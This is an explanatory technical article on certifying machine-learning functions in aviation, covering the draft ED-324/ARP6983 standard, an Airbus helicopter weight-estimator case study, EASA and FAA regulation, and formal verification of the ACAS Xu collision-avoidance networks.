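EUROCAE's working group WG-114, which Airbus and Thales co-chair, has worked on the text with SAE's committee G-34 since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides that the joint committee showed at an FAA meeting, lists industry, authorities and universities as contributors. The FAA is also a full member of EUROCAE, according to EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2026). The firms that will have to follow the standard are therefore writing much of it, alongside the regulators who may later accept it. Outsiders can object through ballots and consultations, and have done so. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments.

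The publication date has slipped several times, from the end of 2025 on an older EUROCAE page, to June 2026 in the slides, to the third quarter of 2026 in EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EUROCAE's current page for the group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. The delay is not unusual, since DO-178C also took more than six years. EUROCAE has narrowed the title since it put the draft out for comment in August 2025. It then called the draft a process standard for approving products that implement AI, and now calls it "considerations" for systems that use machine learning.

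### What the first issue covers

The slides describe Draft 7, the version EUROCAE released for consultation. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers. Learning must also end before the model enters service, which excludes systems that adapt in flight, so only level 0 on Thales's adaptability scale qualifies. A developer could still retrain a model on the ground and release it as a new version, with new evidence.

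Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, has to wait for a second issue. The group plans to report by the end of June 2027 on what the standard lacks for it. Language models do not fit the first issue either, although the slides do not mention them. They learn mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Even if the next word counts as a label, developers usually go on to adjust the model with reinforcement learning. They would also find it very hard to state the range of sentences for which they had tested the model.

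The draft also limits how critical a learned item can be. Engineers must first assess how badly the function could fail, and they cannot use the standard if the item needs more than level C, the level for failures with "major" effects. For ground systems the limit is AL 3 or SWAL 2, the rough equivalents in two other software standards. Because the limit applies to the item, a designer could still put a level C network inside a more critical function if independent conventional parts protect against its errors, but the draft excludes a network that lands an airliner without a backup.

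The first issue also excludes information security and human factors, on which separate subgroups are preparing reports. The omission of security would matter more to a military user, who has to expect deliberate attacks, than to an airline.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers usually draw software development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each stage against its requirements. ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. In the left-hand V, a team specifies, trains and checks a model on ordinary computers. In the right-hand V, engineers turn the model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it there. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, explains that the standard reuses DO-178C and its hardware counterpart DO-254 extensively. Much of the right-hand V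 should therefore be familiar to an assessor.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) illustrates what each step produces. It describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. Most of the team works at Airbus Helicopters and the rest at ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory. No onboard sensor measures weight, so the present method adds up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, using deliberately pessimistic figures. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings, since a heavy helicopter climbs less well, and help operators judge how much life a mechanical part has left.

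### Requirements and the operational design domain

An assessor would begin with documents that set out how the function can fail, how severe each failure would be, and what assurance level follows. These documents have little to do with machine learning. Valot and colleagues assume that this work is already done and that the resulting assurance level is C.

The engineers then define the boundary of the machine learning constituent, ED-324's term for one or more models and the data processing they need to run. The standard treats the constituent as a single unit for assurance. In the estimator, the constituent checks that the inputs are in range, rescales them, runs the network and converts the result back to kilograms.

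The requirements inside this boundary look different from those for written code. Nobody can state the correct weight for every combination of sensor readings, so the team limits the error over many take-offs instead:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |true weight − estimated weight|

This must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, which is 150 kg on a five-tonne helicopter, or roughly the weight of two passengers. The estimates must also explain more than 80% of the variation in the true weights (R² above 0.8). Without this second requirement, a model could meet the 3% limit on a fleet of similarly loaded helicopters by giving nearly the same estimate every time.

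The next item of evidence is the operational design domain, which sets a minimum and a maximum for each of the 14 quantities the estimator reads, including speed, altitude and engine power. The estimator reads them twice a second for 25 steps, or about 12 seconds of flight. Engineers can narrow the domain where they have little data or the model performs poorly. The constituent must mark its output invalid whenever the inputs fall outside the domain. An assessor would expect to see the limits, the reasons for them, and tests of the code that enforces them.

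Limits like these allow more combinations of readings than real take-offs produce, so all 14 readings could be individually normal while their combination appears nowhere in the data. Engineers can add rules to exclude the combinations they think of. For the rest, the system design includes another learned model that detects unfamiliar inputs and would warn users when not to trust the estimate. That model learns without labelled answers, which puts it outside ED-324's first issue and leaves it with no agreed route to approval.

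### Data and training

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness. An assessor should see a written requirement for each and a record of how the data set meets it. The estimator's data come from Airbus helicopters in service around the world, a considerable advantage over simulated flights. The team kept 2,110 samples out of training for the final test.

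The assessor should ask how the true weights in such a data set were established, since the helicopters have no weight sensor and any error in those weights limits what the test can show. The assessor should also check how the developer separated training from test data. If two take-offs by the same helicopter on the same afternoon are split between the training and test data, the test is easier than it looks.

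The readings then need rescaling. Speed runs from 0 to 90 metres per second and altitude from 0 to 6,000 metres, so without rescaling the training would give altitude too much influence. Each reading becomes a number between 0 and 1:

scaled reading = (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The team takes the minimum and maximum from the sensor's specified range, because later flights might produce readings outside the range in the training data.

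The output uses the same kind of scale, from the operating empty weight to the maximum take-off weight, and the network's last step clips any value outside that range. The estimator would therefore show an overloaded helicopter as being exactly at its maximum take-off weight. As specified, it could support terrain warnings but could not work as an overload alarm. An assessor could not learn this from the accuracy figures alone, which is a good reason to read the data-processing requirements.

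The model is a long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. This one reads the 12 seconds both forwards and backwards. The software clears the memory before each estimate, so identical readings always give identical estimates. The main product of training is a model description, which contains the network's structure and all its trained weights in a common exchange format. An assessor can use it to confirm that the model on the aircraft is the one the developers tested.

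### Verifying the trained model

The team ran the trained model on the 2,110 test samples and also examined how it responds to tiny numerical changes.

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | below 3% | 1.9% |
| Upper bound on that mean, at 99% confidence | below 3.15% | below 2% |
| R² | above 80% | 84.9% |
| Lower bound on R², at 99% confidence | above 76% | above 82.8% |
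| Change in scaled output when inputs move by the smallest step the number format allows | below 0.001 | met in 16-bit integer and 32-bit formats |

The confidence bounds come from bootstrapping. A computer draws errors at random from the test results, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates their mean. After 10,000 repetitions, the spread of the means shows how much the result depends on which take-offs were in the test set. A separate calculation, which assumes the errors follow a bell curve, gave a minimum of 1,811 samples, so the test set was large enough by that measure too.

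These bounds account only for random sampling error. If an operator starts flying heavy loads from hot, high airfields that are rare in the fleet data, the 99% figure is no longer reliable. EASA therefore also wants evidence of how the operator will detect falling performance after deployment.

The team used a proof for one requirement, that arithmetic inside the network never produces numbers too large for the computer to store. A method called interval bound propagation calculates the range of values each layer could produce from the full range of possible inputs, so engineers can show that none will overflow. The team also replaced some of the network's mathematical functions with a clamp, which turns any value below 0 into 0 and any value above 1 into 1. The clamp keeps the ranges bounded and runs faster, but it can reduce accuracy, so the developer may have to train the model further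 and check it again.

### Implementation and verification on the target hardware

In the right-hand V, the engineers return to DO-178C. Valot and colleagues say it is unclear how the model's requirements should connect to the high-level requirements in that standard, and they treat the two as the same. This choice is sensible because a tester can then check the finished software directly against the 3% error limit.

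The engineers describe the network's calculations in Scade, a modelling tool that generates C code. The generator is qualified, meaning its supplier has already produced evidence that the code matches the model, so the team can skip much of the low-level testing. The trained weights go into a separate data file. The aircraft's computer verifies that file's checksum at power-on, before using the network.

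Separating the weights from the code also makes retraining easier, because a developer can replace the data file without changing the program or its evidence. The new weights must stay within a limit for which engineers have shown that the program is safe from overflow. The team bases the limit on the total size of the weights before training, since ordinary training tends to keep them below it. Developers must still rerun the accuracy tests for each new set of weights, so the method removes only part of the work of frequent updates.

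The most important check compares the trained model with the version on the aircraft's computer. The team built nine versions, using two processors and several compilers, number formats and settings. To pass, a version had to match the trained model's output to the last bit for every test input, and eight of the nine did.

The ninth failed because of rounding. Its compiler had combined each multiplication and addition into a single instruction, which rounds once at the end instead of after each operation. On a computer that keeps three digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 if the machine rounds the product to 1.02 first, and to 0.0001 if it does not. In a network, these differences carry from one step to the next. When the engineers set the compiler to follow the arithmetic standard strictly, the outputs matched.

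Exact agreement is useful even for an estimator with a mean error of 1.9%, because the accuracy results from the left-hand V carry over without any argument about how much a small discrepancy matters. The comparison covers only the test inputs. For all other inputs, the claim that both versions compute the same function depends on the qualified generator and on the engineers' inspection of the Scade model against the model description.

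An assessor would also want timing evidence. The network must finish within a millisecond, and the team measured its speed on both processors. A full certification project would also need a worst-case timing analysis that includes delays from other programs sharing the processor. Valot and colleagues describe their work as a good starting point for certification, which seems fair.

### From a hazard target to a permitted error

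The team chose the 3% limit without deriving it from a hazard target. A real project would have to justify the limit. The following calculation shows how, using invented figures for a terrain warning.

Suppose that a warning comes too late if the estimator puts the weight too low by more than 10% of the maximum, and that engineers class this failure as major. The target is then about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Suppose also that the helicopter meets terrain where the weight affects the warning once in 100 flight hours, and that the crew fails to notice the danger unaided one time in ten. If q is the chance of such an underestimate, and the factors are independent:

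10⁻² × q × 10⁻¹ ≤ 10⁻⁵, and therefore q ≤ 10⁻²

The model may make this error on at most one take-off in a hundred. By the 3/p rule for failure-free tests, the team could show this at 95% confidence with 300 representative take-offs and no such underestimate. If the assessor gives no credit for the crew's eyesight, q drops to one in a thousand and the test needs 3,000 take-offs, more than the team's test set contains. In practice the limit would be stricter, since sensor and computer failures also count towards the 10⁻⁵.

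For a catastrophic failure, which has a target of 10⁻⁹, the first calculation would need 3 million take-offs. This may explain why the committee started with level C as the standard's ceiling, though it does not prove that the ceiling is right.

A limit on the mean error still allows large errors. If the mean is 2% of the maximum weight, errors of 10% of that weight or more could occur on up to 20% of take-offs, with exact estimates on the rest. If the mean is 3%, they could occur on up to 30%. The estimator's real errors are very unlikely to follow this pattern, but the requirement allows it. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate limit on large underestimates, measured in the conditions where they are dangerous.

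The committee's slides treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. A "correct" estimator can therefore give a wrong weight on a particular take-off. The aircraft's safety assessment has to allow for that error, much as it would for an imprecise sensor, and cannot take a passed test as proof that the estimator will not fail.

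### How far the trials have got

Dmitriev and colleagues have taken a harder function, reading airport signs from camera images, to level C on paper. They first designed a sign classifier for level D, where most of the problems with neural networks do not arise because DO-178C does not require engineers to trace the source code or measure how much of it the tests run. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they reached level C by using two dissimilar networks, an established way to build a more dependable function from less dependable parts, and added methods for managing the training data.

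The title describes the system only as "certifiable", which does not mean it has been certified. The design depends on the two networks failing independently. Butler and Finelli's evidence on separately written programs gives some reason to doubt that they would, and both networks are exposed to the same faded paint and low sun. The approach is still useful because it shows that a developer may be able to reach level C with existing rules and a suitable architecture.

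The ADIMA study had a different limitation, which was that many of the objectives did not apply to its system because a human stays in charge. This makes an early approval easier, but a project that can skip an objective produces no evidence that anyone can meet it. Similar products are in development. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes a finalist in an EASA competition that helps crews compare options in flight. Its maker, Kairós, stresses that the pilot still decides. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. The safety of the flight still depends on the system's advice if pilots usually follow it.

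Probably no authority has yet certified a machine-learning function for civil aircraft. The most promising candidate was a system that detects other air traffic. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said it might be certified early in 2026. EASA's summary of its recent AI work, written for the September conference, covers guidance, a rule proposal and research but mentions no approved product.

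### EASA's route to a means of compliance

In Europe the law has to contain requirements for AI before EASA can recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance with them.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI and refers to the draft of ED-324. It responds to the EU AI Act, which leaves aviation products largely to aviation law. The comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet answered the comments. A second proposal will fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as its date, but it had not appeared by September.

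Until this is finished, EASA can deal with individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features the existing rules do not cover. Soudain said the agency was updating such conditions for large aeroplanes. A company can therefore apply now, but it has to negotiate much of what ED-324 would settle in advance.

EASA also publishes concept papers, which are guidance that usually appears before its rules. They grade AI by the role left to people. At Level 0 the system only processes information, with no link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic), and took comments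 until 12 August.

These levels are different from assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure can do. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot could need level C evidence if bad advice would significantly reduce safety margins, while a Level 3 drone that inspects crops over empty fields might need much less.

EASA's proposal and the draft standard also cover different techniques. The proposal includes unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled data, but ED-324's first issue does not. European rules could therefore allow the helicopter's detector of unfamiliar inputs while the standard offers no method for approving it, and Airbus would have to propose its own.

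### Where the FAA differs

The FAA is not preparing an equivalent set of AI rules under an AI law. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes to work within the existing aviation system, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where possible. The simplest course would be for the FAA to accept ARP6983 through an advisory circular, as it did with DO-178C.

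The roadmap's main technical distinction is between learned AI, which stays fixed in service, and learning AI, which keeps changing. This fits ED-324 well because the standard's first issue covers only fixed models. EASA classifies AI by the human's role, which has more effect on the evidence required about a cockpit assistant's users.

The two agencies also describe AI differently. EASA refers to human-AI teams, while the FAA warns against personifying AI and wants engineers to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. This difference has some practical effect because EASA's framework covers human factors and ethics, such as fairness and the use of personal data, as well as assurance. A manufacturer could probably use the same ED-324 evidence about a model for both agencies, but would need additional material for EASA.

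The joint standard is the best chance of avoiding two separate technical processes, but it will work only if neither agency adds many conditions of its own when accepting the text. The agencies' acceptance documents may therefore matter to manufacturers nearly as much as the standard.

### Air traffic control

ED-324 also covers ground equipment, including systems for air traffic control. EASA slides on the website of ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, list possible uses that include detecting conflicts between aircraft and managing traffic flow. A developer would follow the same W-shaped lifecycle as for an aircraft, but would define the operational design domain by airspace, traffic patterns and radar coverage instead of speed and engine power.

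The domain is harder to keep stable for ground-based systems. A conflict detector trained on one region's traffic may encounter different routes in another, and an airspace redesign can change the traffic within one region overnight. The provider would then need either to show that the existing evidence still applies or to collect more.

Approval also works differently. An aircraft's type certificate covers its equipment, whereas in Europe the authorities oversee air traffic service providers and, under rules adopted in 2023, the equipment they use. EASA certifies the most safety-relevant equipment, such as tools for keeping aircraft apart, and accepts declarations for some of the rest. Another EUROCAE group, WG-130, was set up to support this framework. It found that the existing software standards for ground systems, ED-153 and ED-109A, need revision because they do not clearly separate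 the design of equipment from the way a provider configures and uses it. Learning assurance for air traffic control will therefore have to connect to standards that are still changing.

The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors, which is a particular weakness for conflict detection. A detector can miss a pair of aircraft without causing an accident, because the controller may see them and airliners carry their own collision-avoidance systems. But controllers may come to check a good detector less carefully, as Delavallade warned of plant operators, and the first issue contains no method for testing the detector and controller together.

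In the United States, the FAA's dual role also raises a question of independence. The agency both regulates aviation safety and operates the air traffic control system, so it would buy a learned conflict detector, use it and oversee its safety. A separate office within the FAA supervises the controllers' organisation, but both answer to the same administrator.

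## ACAS Xu: mathematical proof applied to a collision-avoidance network

The helicopter team proved only that no number inside its weight estimator can overflow, and relied on tests for the rest. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, can establish much more about some networks. Researchers have applied it for almost a decade to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft.

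### A lookup table and the networks that copied it

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed the TCAS equipment on today's airliners. Its designers built a mathematical model of encounters between two aircraft. They then had a computer score each possible manoeuvre in every situation in the model and stored the scores in a large lookup table. In flight, the drone's computer finds the situation in the table nearest to the current one and advises the manoeuvre with the best score.

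*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table for horizontal turns. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The system can advise "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to either side. The table holds five scores for each of 120 million situations, or 600 million numbers, and needs more than 2 GB. Modern hardware could store that easily, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version smaller than about 120 MB that would run on older equipment.

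Researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, then replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each small network takes the other five quantities as inputs and gives five scores. It has 300 hidden units in six layers of 50, with 13,305 adjustable numbers in total. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks fit in about 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

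In simulated encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smooths out jumps between neighbouring entries. But where the table advised a turn, one version of the network chose the same turn in 90% to 94% of situations, and a certifier would want to know what it did in the others.

The networks have remained a research prototype. ACAS Xu itself uses lookup tables, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking them by converting them into graphs of yes-or-no tests instead of neural networks.

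### How a proof works

Every hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs, passes the total on if it is positive, and outputs zero if it is negative. A tiny network shows how engineers can prove things about such units. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = h1 − 2 × h2

Suppose a certifier wants proof that y never falls below −0.1. The quickest method is interval bound propagation, which the helicopter team used to rule out overflow. As x runs from 0 to 1, h1 also runs from 0 to 1, and h2 runs from 0 to 0.5. The smallest y these ranges allow is 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. Since the range [−1, 1] includes values below −0.1, the method neither proves nor disproves the claim.

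The property is true all the same. The bound of −1 combines h1 = 0, which happens only at x = 0, with h2 = 0.5, which happens only at x = 1. Splitting the problem at x = 0.5, where h2 switches on, gets rid of this impossible combination:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, h2 is 0, so y = x, which rises from 0 to 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, h2 is x − 0.5, so y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which falls from 0.5 to 0.

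The true range of y is therefore [0, 0.5], and two lines of algebra have covered infinitely many inputs.

Splitting works because a ReLU network becomes a linear formula once each unit is fixed as on or off. However, the number of cases can double with every unit. Practical verifiers avoid most of these cases by using ranges to show that a unit is always on or always off. In the example, h1 needs no split because x is never negative.

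### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Early tools could verify networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended verification to the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300. The program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property being checked. It adapts the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, and lets a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule during the search. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after several repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Any input the program finds is a counterexample that shows the property is false, and if it rules out every case, the property holds.

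They checked ten properties, not all of them on every network.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
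| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead (two variants), the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False | 11 hours |

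The other three properties each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved them in between 6 and 50 hours.

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. They may be right, but they were judging the property to be wrong rather than the networks, and in a real certification someone other than the developer should make that decision. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also found. The researchers planned to fix it by retraining the network, and would then have to prove all of that network's properties again.

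### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification programs since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

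The ACAS Xu problems are now easy for verification tools. The competition uses the same ten properties but checks the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools settled every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on property 1, though on older hardware.

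The winner's results on other sets show how much further the methods now reach.

| Problem set | Input values | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
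| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The image-recognition network VGG16 has 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. The properties to be proved matter more, and most of those for image networks are very narrow.

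A certifier would also have to trust the verification tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, and the overall winner gave one. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but exposing a false proof requires finding an input that breaks the property. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT's answers may all be right, but the set's designers had already removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" could have scored just as well.

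Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. The organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. If such a tool replaced tests in a certification project, its supplier would presumably need to show that it works, as the supplier of the helicopter team's code generator did. In the long term, the organisers want every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. This would be better because the certifier could rely on a small checker and would not need to trust the verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

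### Collisions that the proofs did not rule out

All ten ACAS Xu properties concern a single output from a single network. In flight, the system updates its advice every second as the drone turns and the geometry changes, and the new advice may come from a different network. A sequence of advisories can lead to a collision even if each one looks sensible on its own.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They made the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, the drone follows advice instantly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided these into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where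 the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the later positions, and repeated this until the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. When they found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

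Bak and Tran usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the drone back into that path. In another, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passes directly behind the drone and the bearing input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. They think this jump probably caused the collision.

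They proved the rounded version safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise) and the intruder flew at any speed in the system's range. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision when using the original networks. They also proved the rounded version safe for one pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder.

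Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, there was about one collision in every 14 batches, so a developer who ran a single batch would probably have seen none.

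"Unsafe" is a strict label here, because a slow drone cannot always escape a fast intruder and regulators normally ask whether a collision-avoidance system reduces collisions overall. One of the failures arose because the system starts giving advice too late for a slow drone, and Bak and Tran suggest extending its range. They did not run the same analysis on the original table, so their results do not show how many collisions come from compressing it. The tail chase is harder to excuse, since the system created a collision that would not have happened without it. A certifier who saw only the ten properties would have had no reason to suspect this failure.

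### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after almost every step. In the small example, the true minimum of y is 0, so a rounding error of a millionth cannot push it below −0.1. If the certifier had instead asked for proof that y is never negative, the same error could make the computed y negative, even though the property holds in exact arithmetic.

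*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit these rounding errors. Jia and Rinard tested small image classifiers, not ACAS Xu. They started with images for which a verifier had certified that no change within a set limit would alter the network's answer. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched within the limit for a change that altered the answer because of rounding. They tried 32 images from each of two collections on five versions of the software that runs the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On the version with the largest rounding errors, which used a fast method for graphics processors, they succeeded in 32 of 64 cases.

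Their images were artificial because they had tuned the brightness to sit on the edge, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations around unaltered test images. Reluplex has the same weakness in principle. Katz and colleagues limited its rounding errors but acknowledged that they could not guarantee its answers.

A developer can account for rounding error by having the verifier assume the largest possible error at each step, or by using a network that calculates in whole numbers. Jia and Rinard warn that proving the property with a margin to spare guarantees nothing unless someone has also bounded the error. That bound depends on the software and the processor, so a proof about the trained model does not automatically apply to the version on the aircraft, even when the two give the same output for every test input.

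### Safety nets

A different design leaves the network's mistakes in place and stores corrections for them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested it at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. They ran each trained network on every situation in the lookup table and saved each situation where it gave the wrong advice, together with the right advice. In operation, the computer rounds the current situation to the nearest one in the table. If that situation is one of the saved ones, the computer uses the stored advice. Otherwise, it runs the network.

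The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer. Contrary to ordinary machine-learning practice, the team trained and tested on the same data and encouraged the network to memorise it, since there were no unseen cases to generalise to. EASA asks developers to bound how much worse a model will do on new data, but acknowledges in its guidance that the usual theory gives bounds too loose to be useful for large networks. The safety net reduces that drop in performance to zero on the grid.

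Christensen and colleagues tested two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. The networks were right for 99.65% of HCAS situations and 97.77% of VCAS situations. The networks and the lists of their errors took up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

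The memory saving is less impressive than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, and the simplified systems are far smaller problems. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points. Since the safety net reproduces only the best advice and not the scores, a plain table with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, a plain table would take about 35 MiB, and the team estimates that tighter packing would shrink its own system to about 20 MiB. The network may be more useful at full scale, where each part of the ACAS Xu table would have over a billion situations, but the team has not built a system that large.

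Dropping the scores also prevents the computer from averaging them over several positions where the intruder might be. Julian and colleagues kept the scores because sensors are imprecise, and the computer uses this average to choose the best advice.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Between them, the advice depends on how well the nearest point represents the real situation. An earlier version of the design, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, used Reluplex and other verifiers to check whole regions between grid points, but it covered only aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds and still had to check 304,000 regions. Neither version corrects errors in the table itself, so if the table turns a drone into an intruder's path, the safety net will too.

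The design therefore suits a network that compresses a known, finite table of correct answers. It would not work for the helicopter's weight estimator, which has no such table, let alone for a network that processes camera images.

### Why camera images are harder

Part of the difference is the number of inputs. Dividing each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 regions to check, while doing the same for the 3,072 values in a tiny CIFAR image gives 10³⁰⁷². Verifiers can handle images only by checking very small changes to one image at a time.

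The larger problem is specifying what the proof should establish. For ACAS Xu, "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" translates into limits on distance, angle and speed, and an expert can say which turn is correct. No one can write comparable limits on pixel values that cover every picture of a tank and exclude every picture of a lorry. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning the network's answer stays the same if each pixel in a particular photograph changes by no more than a small amount. For the vision transformers, that amount was 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

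Such a proof is useful against small deliberate alterations, such as those in Thales's attack on the tank picture. It does not apply to another photograph of the same tank, taken from behind or with vegetation covering it. It also does not show that the original answer was right, because a verifier can prove that a wrong answer is stable. This matters for the competition's two vision transformers, which classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

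Robustness can be the wrong requirement for a railway inspection camera. A hairline crack may differ from sound metal by a slight darkening of a few pixels. If the permitted changes include that darkening, a network proven never to change its answer will miss the crack.

Some researchers describe the changes in physical terms. In the competition's indoor set, the camera moves, which is much closer to what a robot encounters in use, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Others attach a second network that generates images from a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, and verify the two networks together, which brings the problem back to about five inputs. Several tools settled all 60 such problems for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. However, the proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, and someone would still have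 to show that these include images of real runways in rain or low sun.

Engineers can still prove properties of the parts of a vision system that work with numbers. For example, they could prove that a train's controller brakes whenever the detector reports an obstacle within 400 metres. They would have to rely on test data, and on any monitors and backups around the detector, for assurance that it reports the obstacle at all.

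## X-62A and Rafale: clearing AI to fly on combat aircraft

Neural networks have flown a full-size fighter in mock combat, although nobody had proved anything about them first. The US Air Force relied on protections including automatic cut-offs and pilots who could take over. These were enough for a test aircraft, but whether they would be enough in service depends on what the network does. A simple monitor can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground but cannot check whether the aircraft is attacking the right target.

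### Who clears a military aircraft

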